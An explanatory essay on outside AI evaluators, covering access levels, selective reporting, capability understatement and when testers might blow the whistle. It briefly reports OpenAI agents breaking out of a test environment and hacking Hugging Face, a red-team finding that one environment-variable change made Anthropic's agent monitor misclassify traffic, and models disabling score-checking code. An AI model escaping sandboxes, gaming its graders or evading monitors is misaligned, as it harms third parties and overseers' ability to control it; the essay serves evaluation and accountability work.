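# Selective reporting, understated capability and flagged risk: when can an outside AI tester blow the whistle?

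## What does an outside tester do before a release, and what can they see?

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model before its release to find out what it can do and how risky it is. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI run these tests in-house. For some models they also bring in outside testers from independent organisations or public institutes.

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger discovered through one's work, whether to a superior, an authority or the public. The typical whistleblower is an employee. An outside tester also learns about a developer through work, but has a different employer and usually sees far less of the company than its staff do, which limits what the tester can notice and report.

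### The testers and their tests

Few organisations do this work. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how far models can get through long tasks on their own and reviews developers' own risk reports. Apollo Research is best known for its tests of deception, and SecureBio works on biological risks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body.

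Developers do not always pay outside testers. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access and tokens, the units of text developers use to measure how much a model is used.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the change of name, gives a fair idea of what the testing involves. In the kind that takes the fewest resources, software puts a set of questions to the model, and another model marks the answers using a scheme that experts wrote. In an agent test, the model gets tools and a long task, such as breaking into a practice computer system to find a hidden string of text. In red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help out of the model. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as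 a search engine. AISI ran these tests in tiers. The automated tests took a few days. A worrying or surprising result led to a week or two of manual work, then several weeks of full expert testing if the concern persisted.

Much of the skill in testing is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance through better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts or further training. AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated user could. It also thought the science was too young for outside tests to certify any system as safe. Researchers told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results still reveal little about how a model will behave outside the test settings. So two competent teams can disagree about a model without either having done anything wrong.

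Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside testers have typically examined a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one moment in its training, through an API. An API (application programming interface) lets the tester's software send prompts to the model and receive its answers while the model stays on the developer's servers. Sometimes the developer supplies a variant without the usual refusals, so that the tester can measure what the model can do without those safeguards.

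The checkpoint may not be the model that the public gets. ARC, the research centre that METR grew out of, tested GPT-4 before its launch. The post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early caveat that judging the launched model reliably would require experiments on the final version and fine-tuning (further training) by ARC itself. In the same post, METR describes its early pre-deployment work as informal pilots and calls for formal arrangements and access commitments.

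### From a test result to a release

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says the usual procedure has two stages. The developer first tests whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and tests them, and can still release the model if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

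Outside testers can come in at either stage, and the Forum sorts their work by its purpose. They may check the developer's tests and reasoning, apply methods they choose themselves, or design a test for a field where the developer lacks expertise. The purpose determines what a tester gets to see. A tester who reviews the developer's reasoning needs its documentation, including the thresholds and the criteria for accepting a risk, while an API key can be enough for one who runs their own tests.

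The frameworks give developers wide discretion over whether to use outside testers. Charnock and colleagues quote policies in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for external testing "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". A model may go through several rounds of testing, fixing and retesting before the developer decides whether to release it.

Developers usually publish a system card with a model, a document that describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card can include an outside tester's findings. For GPT-5 in 2025, METR gave OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, and OpenAI's system card has a section on METR's evaluation. METR also published its own report. Sato, answering readers on METR's behalf, said it had redacted details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context around the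 interim report. He wrote that none of this had affected the conclusions. The GPT-5 case is about as good as the usual arrangement gets, because readers could compare METR's account with OpenAI's.

### Four things a tester might notice

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, set out what a tester might come across that would be worth reporting. They wrote for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), two groups that want changes to a bill of that name before the US Congress. Their concern is with researchers whose employer has a partnership with a developer, rather than a paid contract, and whom the bill as drafted would leave unprotected. Such researchers, they argue, are well placed to observe four things:

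- selective reporting of evaluation results by the developer;
- an evaluation structured so that it predictably understated the model's capability;
- misrepresentation of results to regulators;
- deployment of a system whose evaluations flagged substantial risks.

Gitau and colleagues give no worked case of any of these, and "well placed" needs qualifying. A tester with API access knows their own prompts, transcripts and scores, which version the developer said it was supplying, how long they had it, and under what settings. After the release they can read the system card like anyone else, but they have to infer the rest.

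Selective reporting means publishing or passing on only some results, so that the reader gets a different picture from the one the full results give. A tester who found something alarming can check whether the system card includes the finding and conveys what it means. Few people outside the company have this direct evidence, but it covers only the tester's own results. If the developer ran fifty internal tests and published thirty, the tester couldn't tell from the card that there had been twenty more.

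Capability is understated when the way a test was built makes the measured result lower than what the model could do for a competent user. How much an outside tester can see of this depends on who built the test. If the tester built it, the developer's influence lies in the access it gave: the number of days, the tools, the token limit, and whether the tester could read the model's reasoning. The tester knows these limits first-hand, as well as any request for more that the developer turned down, and can often judge that they would lower a score. It is harder to tell why the developer imposed them, because a developer that was short of time before a launch and one that wanted a low score could send the same email. If the developer built and ran the test itself, an outsider normally has only the published description to go on.

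A developer's dealings with regulators are the hardest for an outside tester to see. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers of the most advanced models to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of those models. The law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The tester is not a party to that correspondence, but might suspect a false statement if the developer or the regulator later said something in public that contradicted the tester's own results. A tester at a public institute can see somewhat more, since they know at least what the developer told the institute.

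When a developer releases a model despite a flagged risk, the outside tester can show that the warning came before the release, because they know what they warned of and the release is public. They don't see what the developer did in between. The developer may have added safeguards, retrained the model, or restricted who could use it. Under the two-stage procedure, a dangerous result followed by a release is what we would expect if the safeguards worked. To judge whether the developer addressed the warning, and how well, the tester needs internal evidence that may not appear in the card.

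So an API tester has good evidence about how their own findings were treated and the conditions of their own test, but little about anything else. Gitau and colleagues' claim is more convincing for testers with more inside access.

### Inside the company

A middle level of access has existed for some time. For its review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Reviews of this kind can lead to public criticism. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that a section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger of models automating research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published that review with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's planned changes. Both sides had agreed to the publication, so this was not whistleblowing, though such criticism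 might otherwise have reached the public only through a whistleblower.

An embedded assessment goes further by giving evaluators access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's, usually while they work in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues count METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single environment variable, a setting stored outside the program's code, caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and prompting a model through an API would not have revealed it.

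The second took place at OpenAI in July and August, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, worked on site for six days in all. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the period studied as 26 June to 13 July. The three could ask how OpenAI had compiled the data, and when the first set of transcripts had gaps, they requested a fuller one. An API tester has no such way to find out what the developer left out.

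Both visits were limited. At Anthropic, one person examined part of one system. At OpenAI, as Charnock and colleagues recount, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Neither visit was a pre-deployment evaluation. The person at Anthropic tested a monitoring system and the investigators at OpenAI reconstructed an incident, so none of them could watch a developer choose which results to publish or decide on a release.

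Longer arrangements have followed since September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would evaluate its models. It wrote that embedded evaluators would be able to follow its decisions on how it builds and deploys the models. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against commercial ties of this sort.

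A METR team began work in October with employee-like access to Anthropic, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team has six members, who have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio, which has a lower tier of access, needs approval to publish. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, adds that the six work under binding agreements and separately from METR colleagues on other projects.

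An embedded tester may see much better evidence than an API tester but be unable to publish most of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large product of the Anthropic arrangement, is an example. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and described the kinds of evidence they covered.

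Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell onsite reviewers more in informal conversation than through formal channels, possibly including concerns they have not raised with management. An embedded tester could therefore hear, second-hand, about withheld results or the reasons for a release.

Neither CNBC's account of the evaluators nor Gitau and colleagues' argument for protecting them names an outside tester who has publicly blown the whistle on a developer. This is weak evidence that no tester has reported a developer, since a confidential report to an authority would leave no public trace. The nearest case in the news involves insiders. CNBC reports that in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with third-party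 evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is completing contracts with outside assessors.

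## When does selective reporting of results become misconduct?

Every developer runs more tests than it publishes. Engineers try a test on a few questions, find a bug, fix it and start again, and a system card that recorded all of this would be unreadable. An outside tester can therefore infer very little from a missing result alone. The omission matters when the result would have changed a reader's view of the model and the developer gave no hint that the result existed.

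### Dropping a run

A run is one pass of a model through a set of test tasks. *Best Practice* is the nearest thing to a common standard for keeping and discarding runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for third-party evaluators. The group advises them to start with small debugging runs, label every run with its purpose, and record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. The guidance covers automated tests and doesn't bind developers, but it gives a tester some idea of the records a competent team would have.

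There can be good reasons to drop both high-scoring and low-scoring runs. A score can be too high because the model found the answers online or disabled the check that marks its work, or too low because the model refused a task, misread the required format or ran on a badly configured server. A developer who investigates only the runs with alarmingly high scores will find real faults in some of them, discard those for sound reasons, and still end up with a result that is too reassuring. This can happen without anyone lying. A tester who suspects it should ask whether the developer looked equally hard at the runs with low scores.

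### Choosing the favourable run or metric

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 50 dangerous tasks, and the developer's alarm threshold is 25%. A quarter of 50 is 12.5, so a run falls below the threshold if the model solves 12 tasks or fewer. The binomial formula gives the probability that it solves exactly k tasks:

P(k) = C(50, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(50 − k)

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to pick k tasks out of 50. Adding up the results for every k from 0 to 12 gives 0.223. About 22% of runs will therefore fall below the threshold, although the model's true rate is above it.

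Now the developer does five independent runs. Each has a 0.777 chance of reaching the threshold, so the chance that all five reach it is 0.777^5, or about 0.28. The chance that at least one run falls below the threshold is therefore about 0.72.

If the developer publishes only the lowest run, it might truthfully report in the system card that the model solved 11 of the 50 tasks, or 22%. But the reader will take this for a typical result and conclude that the model is below the threshold. If the developer had pooled all 250 attempts, the result would have been below 25% only about 4% of the time.

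The example assumes that all the tasks are equally hard for the model. Real test sets mix easy and hard tasks, so scores vary less between repeated runs on the same set, and choosing which run to publish makes less difference. If the model solved the same 15 tasks every time, every run would have the same score. A tester who learns that a developer did five runs and published one still needs to know how much the five scores differed.

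Reporting the uncertainty helps a little. For a score of 12 out of 50, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37%, and a careful reader would notice that the threshold lies well inside it. But the interval assumes that nobody picked the run for its score. Since this run was picked because it scored low, the interval is centred too low.

Publishing only the highest run would mislead in the other direction. A model whose true rate was 20% would reach the threshold in at least one of five runs about 64% of the time. A developer might accept those false alarms as a precaution, and the International Network suggests worst-case statistics for risk assessment. A developer can use any of these rules honestly if it chooses the rule before seeing the scores and publishes it with the result. Researchers in many fields do this through preregistration, which means fixing the method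 before collecting the data.

The choice of metric can change a score more than the choice of run. Suppose the same model makes five independent attempts at each task and succeeds in 30% of attempts on average. If a task counts as solved when at least one of the five attempts succeeds, the score is 83%. If most of the five must succeed, the score is 16%. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. For a danger that needs only one success from someone who can keep trying, such as finding a way into a computer system, the 83% is the most relevant. A developer who switched to the majority rule after seeing the results would need to justify the change.

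### Private variants on a leaderboard

The best-documented case of choosing which results to report comes from marketing. Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena and now as Arena, is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena calls these votes battles and turns them into scores using the Bradley–Terry method. This method estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A high place on the leaderboard is valuable publicity.

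In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. To find models being tested before release, they scraped about 5,800 battles in the first three months of 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. They counted ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Arena's image leaderboard had another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43. Providers could see the private scores and did not have to release every variant.

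The statistical argument is the five-run example turned upside down. Each score is partly luck, because it depends on a limited number of votes. If a provider tests N variants and keeps the highest score, the expected value of that maximum is greater than the expected score of any single variant drawn from the same group:

E[max(score 1, …, score N)] > E[score k], for N ≥ 2

This holds whenever the scores vary at all. The dispute is about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report the result inconsistently, giving about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. On the usual scale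 for such scores, an 11-point lead means winning about 52% of the time, and a 100-point lead about 64%.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the live site. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Arena answered that the confidence intervals of the identical pair overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, and the intervals of the second pair overlap too. But a provider exploits this noise by submitting several variants and keeping the best score, so Arena's answer doesn't solve the problem. Collecting new votes on the released model comes closer to solving it, because luck in the first score doesn't carry over to them.

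Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. Arena also disputed that the practice was secret or reserved for favoured companies. It wrote that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and had helped Cohere test nine of its own models before release. Arena did not dispute the count of 27. The NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* repeats that count, though its abstract does not name Meta.

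Arena's better point is that choosing the best of several models is ordinary product development. A company that builds 27 versions and releases the one people like most has done nothing wrong. Arena added that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, found this disappointing because it didn't address the cherry-picking, since the company could still retract the other scores without the public learning about them.

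Arena still lets providers test several variants and receive the results privately, under the April 2026 policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. If a provider then releases one of them, Arena now labels that variant's score preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

In marketing, a developer gains from high scores, so this kind of selection makes a model look more capable than it is. In a safety report, the developer would gain from low scores on dangerous tasks, because high ones can lead to costly safeguards or a delay. Singh and colleagues show that large developers test many versions of a model and that outsiders may not find out how many. They did not study safety tests, so their findings are not evidence that anyone has selected low scores there. A safety tester could use Arena's remedy and ask for a new run on the chosen version, with the result published whatever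 it is.

### Presenting one version's results as another's

Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 also raised the question of which version of a model a score belongs to. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick, its mid-size model, which put Maverick second on the leaderboard. Researchers noticed in the fine print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had optimised for conversation. The public could not download that version.

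Arena had not banned customised versions, and the entry's name included "Experimental". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, however, there was no notice that the results did not apply to the freely available model. Arena's operators responded by releasing more than 2,000 battles for public review and adding the public version to the site. They also wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

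Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, its vice-president for generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions. As he left the company, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been very upset and had sidelined the whole generative AI group. LeCun's account deserves some caution, because he has also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving to found a company on the premise that such models are a dead end. But his account matches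 Meta's own fine print on the central fact that the tested version was not the public one.

The equivalent in a safety report would be to test an early checkpoint, train the model further and then present the old results as those of the released model. Testing an early checkpoint is normal, and it can even be good practice if the developer later checks whether the results still hold. But a system card is misleading if it doesn't mention the further training, especially if that training made the model better at the dangerous tasks. Even a tester who notices the change usually can't tell how much the two versions differ. When Arena lists a model shortly before its public release, it now requires the provider to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and it removes the score if that turns out to be wrong. A safety tester could ask for the same confirmation,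 or for a list of what changed.

### Reporting only results with safeguards on

A model may be able to explain how to make a chemical weapon but refuse to do so. Testing it before mitigation, with refusals and other safeguards off, measures how much it could help someone who bypassed them, while testing it after mitigation measures how well the safeguards work. A developer who publishes only the post-mitigation results can make a very capable model look weak.

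In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, compared what developers had published about models current around the start of that year.

| Developer and model | What the developer had reported |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Results before and after mitigation |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Results before mitigation, from "low-refusal" versions that it did not clearly define |
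| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Results after mitigation only |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | A statement that it had found no meaningful help for attackers, without detailed results |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | Basic results after mitigation |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No safety results |

Google's gap is more suspicious than Anthropic's, because the half Google had published could make a model look safer than it would be without its safeguards, while Anthropic had published the less flattering half. DeepSeek had published nothing, which is a failure of transparency but not selective reporting, because readers had no partial picture to mislead them. Bowen and colleagues also relied on published documents, so they could not tell whether a developer had withheld a result or never run the test.

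They ran a small experiment on four models to show why both halves matter. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge using chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other three each complied with fewer than 15%.

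Someone who saw only the compliance rates would class both o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro as safe. But o1 knew far more, so getting past its refusals would do far more damage. Reporting only the knowledge scores would leave out the large difference in compliance between o1 and GPT-4o. Bowen and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept with arbitrary risk thresholds.

Developers have since replaced all of the models in this comparison, and expectations have become clearer. The International Network wants evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. A developer in 2026 that published only results with safeguards on, and didn't say so, would have a harder time calling this an oversight. The guidance doesn't show that every developer now publishes both sets of results.

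### Leaving out an outside tester's finding

A tester can easily see that a system card omits their own finding, but the omission can be defensible. The developer may have discovered an error in the test, or the finding may concern a checkpoint that the developer later abandoned. If the card has no section on outside testing, it omits good and bad findings alike.

Publishing the tester's favourable results and leaving out the adverse one is worse, because the reader will assume that the tester found nothing else. The developer also uses the tester's reputation to support a conclusion the tester doesn't hold. A vague summary can have much the same effect. Suppose an outside team got past a model's safeguards in six hours, and the model card mentions only that external experts helped to improve them. That may be accurate, but the reader cannot tell that the safeguards failed, how quickly, or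 whether the developer fixed the weakness.

### Giving a regulator a different picture

Gitau and colleagues list misrepresenting results to regulators separately from selective reporting. The two overlap, since the simplest way to mislead a regulator without writing anything false is to leave something out. In the five-run example, the developer's internal memo might give the average of 30% and conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, while the summary for the regulator mentions only one run, at 22%.

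One warning sign of misrepresentation is that the regulator received a milder account of the risk than the people deciding on the release did. A difference between two documents isn't enough by itself, because a summary leaves out detail and may predate the worrying result. If it does predate the result, the question is whether the developer corrected it later. When internal opinion is divided, a developer can send the regulator the view that prevailed without misleading anyone, as long as that view really did prevail.

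Omitting a result from a submission to a regulator is more serious than omitting it from a system card. The public can compare a card with outside research, while the regulator may have only the developer's submission and may rely on it to decide whether to act. A misleading statement to a regulator can also be unlawful in itself. But an outside tester rarely sees either document, so will struggle to prove it.

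### What a developer may keep back

Some omissions protect the public. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), favours openness by default but lists three kinds of material that evaluators should consider withholding.

The first is test data that would itself be dangerous, such as detailed questions and answers about making weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. The second is the method behind a successful attack on a model's safeguards, because publishing it would show others how to repeat the attack. The third is test questions in general. Developers may train later models on published questions, deliberately or not, and a model's score is then a poor measure of its ability. Evaluators call this contamination, and ISED concludes that only withholding a large share of a test set reduces the risk substantially.

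All three concern how the test works, so none is a reason to hide how the model did. ISED recommends that evaluators who withhold a dataset describe how they built and validated it, perhaps with invented examples, so that others can judge the result. A developer can therefore keep every question of a bioweapons test secret and still publish the score and its uncertainty, the number of runs, the model version, and whether safeguards were on.

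The audience also affects what an evaluator may withhold. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. A method for getting past safeguards does not belong in a public report, but the evaluator can send it securely to the developer or to a government institute. The danger of misuse is therefore a good reason for a developer to leave details out of a system card, but a much weaker reason to leave them out of a submission to a regulator that can protect the information.

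Anthropic's reason for the redactions in METR's October 2026 assessment was commercial secrecy, which is not among ISED's three reasons. It can be a genuine reason, but it is also convenient, because a developer can apply it to almost anything. METR disclosed the redactions, so readers at least knew that they were not seeing everything.

### A test for misconduct

Selective reporting looks like misconduct when the omission was material, known, undisclosed and in the developer's favour. An omission that lacks one of these features may still be bad practice, but it probably has an innocent explanation.

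An omission is material if the missing result would have changed a reasonable reader's conclusion, for instance by moving the model across a threshold. Omitting one of five runs that all scored near 30% would not be material.

An omitted result was known if the people responsible for the report had it and understood what it meant. In a large company, the team that writes the system card may never have heard about an outside tester's email. If a tester sends an important finding in writing to someone responsible for the release, it is much easier to establish later that the result was known.

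Whether an omission was disclosed depends on who relied on the report. A marked redaction counts as disclosure, and so does a plain statement that the developer left out certain results and why. If a regulator received a result in full, leaving it out of the public card does not mislead the regulator.

An omission favours the developer if it makes the model look safer in a safety report or more capable in an advertisement. A tester can judge this without knowing anyone's motives. One favourable omission may be chance, but several in a row are harder to explain that way, since honest mistakes should sometimes make a model look more dangerous than it is.

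Meta's advertised score for Maverick clearly meets three of the four conditions. Second place on the leaderboard mattered to readers, Meta knew it had customised the model, and the score helped Meta. Meta has a partial defence on the fourth condition, disclosure, because its fine print mentioned the experimental version, even if most readers missed it. The 27 private variants are a weaker case because Arena's policy allowed private testing and the two sides disagree on whether the gain was large enough to matter. A developer that had seen all five runs, published only the one at 22% and did not mention the rest would meet all four conditions.

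## When does a test predictably understate what a model can do?

A developer can publish every result it has and still understate what a model can do, if its tests were too weak to reveal it. A tester who suspects this has to examine the test's design: which version of the model was tested, how many attempts it got, which tools it could use and how much time it had.

### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

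If a model completes a dangerous task, the tester learns that there is at least one way to get the model to do it, but a failure shows only that this combination of prompts and tools didn't work. A user with more patience or a better idea might still succeed. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test set-up unless it describes the elicitation used.

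Bayes' rule shows how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose a tester starts out thinking it equally likely that a model has a certain dangerous ability or lacks it. The test finds the ability 60% of the time when the model has it, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it doesn't, perhaps because the model saw the answers in training. After a failed test, the probability that the model has the ability is

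P(able | fail) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

A pass would have raised the probability to about 92%, while a fail leaves a 30% chance that the model has the ability. If better elicitation let the test detect the ability 95% of the time, a fail would leave only a 5% chance. A failed test is therefore more reassuring when the testers tried harder to elicit the ability.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it unclear whether tests underestimate or overestimate the risk from chemical and biological weapons. Both can be right, because a test may understate what a model knows about virology even though that knowledge would be of little use to someone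 who can't work in a laboratory. So a tester who finds a weak test can usually say that it understated the model's capability, but not necessarily that it understated the danger to the public.

Developers have relied heavily on tests that their models failed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) explains that the company was confident in its earlier releases because the models, even without safeguards, had not seemed capable enough to pose severe risks. If a developer releases a model because it seems incapable, and the test understated what the model can do, the developer loses its reason for thinking the release is safe.

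### Attempts, tools and computing time

Suppose a model solves a certain task in 10% of single attempts. In a test that allows one attempt, it will probably fail. A user who can try ten times has much better odds. Each attempt fails with probability 0.9, so if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

The model that seemed unable to do the task will do it for about two in three users who try ten times. A tester would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

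Anyone can calculate this gap without running the full test, by putting a rough success rate from earlier trials into the formula. A test understates capability "predictably" when its designer could have computed the shortfall in advance.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. But an average of 10% could also mean that the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine, so repeated attempts would add nothing. Repeated attempts also help only if the user can recognise a success. This is easy with a software exploit, which either works or doesn't, and hard with a laboratory protocol that takes weeks to try out. A limit of one attempt is therefore most misleading in fields where checking an answer is quick and easy.

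A test can also understate what a model can do if the model lacks good tools or a good scaffold. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it run programs, search the web or work through a long task in steps. *Frontier Lag* cites Apollo Research's observation that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed when testers elicit their abilities better. Weak tools can also lead testers to mistake a tool error for poor reasoning. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, the model reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple mistakes with its tools, such as wrong indentation in a Python script. A user who corrected the indentation would get more out of the model than the test did.

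Computing time is the third resource that testers can limit. Many models do better on hard problems if they can reason for longer, but extra computing time doesn't always help. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, had several copies of a model answer the same biology questions and took the most common answer. Adding copies did not improve the score on either of the two tests they tried. They also found that better scaffolding helped very little with hacking tasks, though they tried it only briefly.

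A tester can check whether more computing time would raise a model's score by plotting the score against computing time. If the curve is still rising at the longest time tested, the reported score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If the curve has flattened, more computing time would not have helped, though a different method might. When METR (2025) reviewed the study by Wallace and colleagues, it asked OpenAI for such plots, and OpenAI supplied them for one evaluation.

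Models that work for long periods are harder to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, the company saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and it paused access while it built new tests. The failures were in how the model behaved and did not reveal hidden abilities, and OpenAI had all the access it wanted. Even a developer that isn't trying to get a low score can use tests that are too short for the model.

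### A version that refuses

Now take a model that refuses 40% of the tasks in a test and solves 60% of those it accepts. If the tester counts a refusal as a failure, the score is

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

If the developer's alarm threshold were 50%, the model would score well below it, even though it solves more than half of what it attempts. Anyone who knew the refusal rate could have predicted this before the test.

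If a model refuses 40% of the tasks and solves 60% of those it attempts, its true ability could be anywhere from 36%, if it would have failed every task it refused, to 76%, if it would have solved them all. We can't assume it is 60%, because the model may have refused the hardest tasks or the easiest ones. To narrow that range, the tester needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse, since better statistics won't help.

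SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-5.5 shows how much the scoring of refusals can matter. On a test about practical laboratory work with human pathogens, GPT-5.5 refused almost no questions and scored 64.7%. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused over 90% of them but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. If refusals counted as zero, Opus 4 would score below 10%. Its score on the questions it answered isn't very reliable either, because they make up less than a tenth of the test, and SecureBio marks such results with a warning sign.

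A model can also refuse a task and still help with it. On some protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 declined to help and then gave a partly correct answer. On one of these tasks, it stated a refusal in every run and still scored above zero. A marker who automatically gave zero for each refusal would have missed this help. OpenAI had switched off its filter for biological content for SecureBio, but the model itself still refused at times, and SecureBio reports that these refusals limited what it could conclude about these tasks.

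### An early checkpoint

Testing an early checkpoint will usually understate the released model's abilities, because later training tends to add to them. But the size of the gap is hard to predict, and the test can overstate them if later training mainly teaches the model to refuse.

Developers sometimes disclose that they tested a checkpoint from before the final model. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, lists a "near-final" checkpoint among the versions tested and warns that the deployed model's performance may vary. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a Financial Times report from April 2025, a former technical employee called testing checkpoints bad practice, while OpenAI maintained that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. An outside tester could settle that dispute by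 rerunning a small part of the test on the released model.

Testers who ask for the final version of a model get less time to test it than those who start early. But early testers may spend their extra time on a version that nobody will use. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change significantly during a long test period before release.

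### Leaving out further training

A test without fine-tuning understates what a misuser could do with a model they can fine-tune. Anyone can download and fine-tune an open-weight model, and some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an API. Omitting fine-tuning matters less for a closed model that nobody outside the company can fine-tune.

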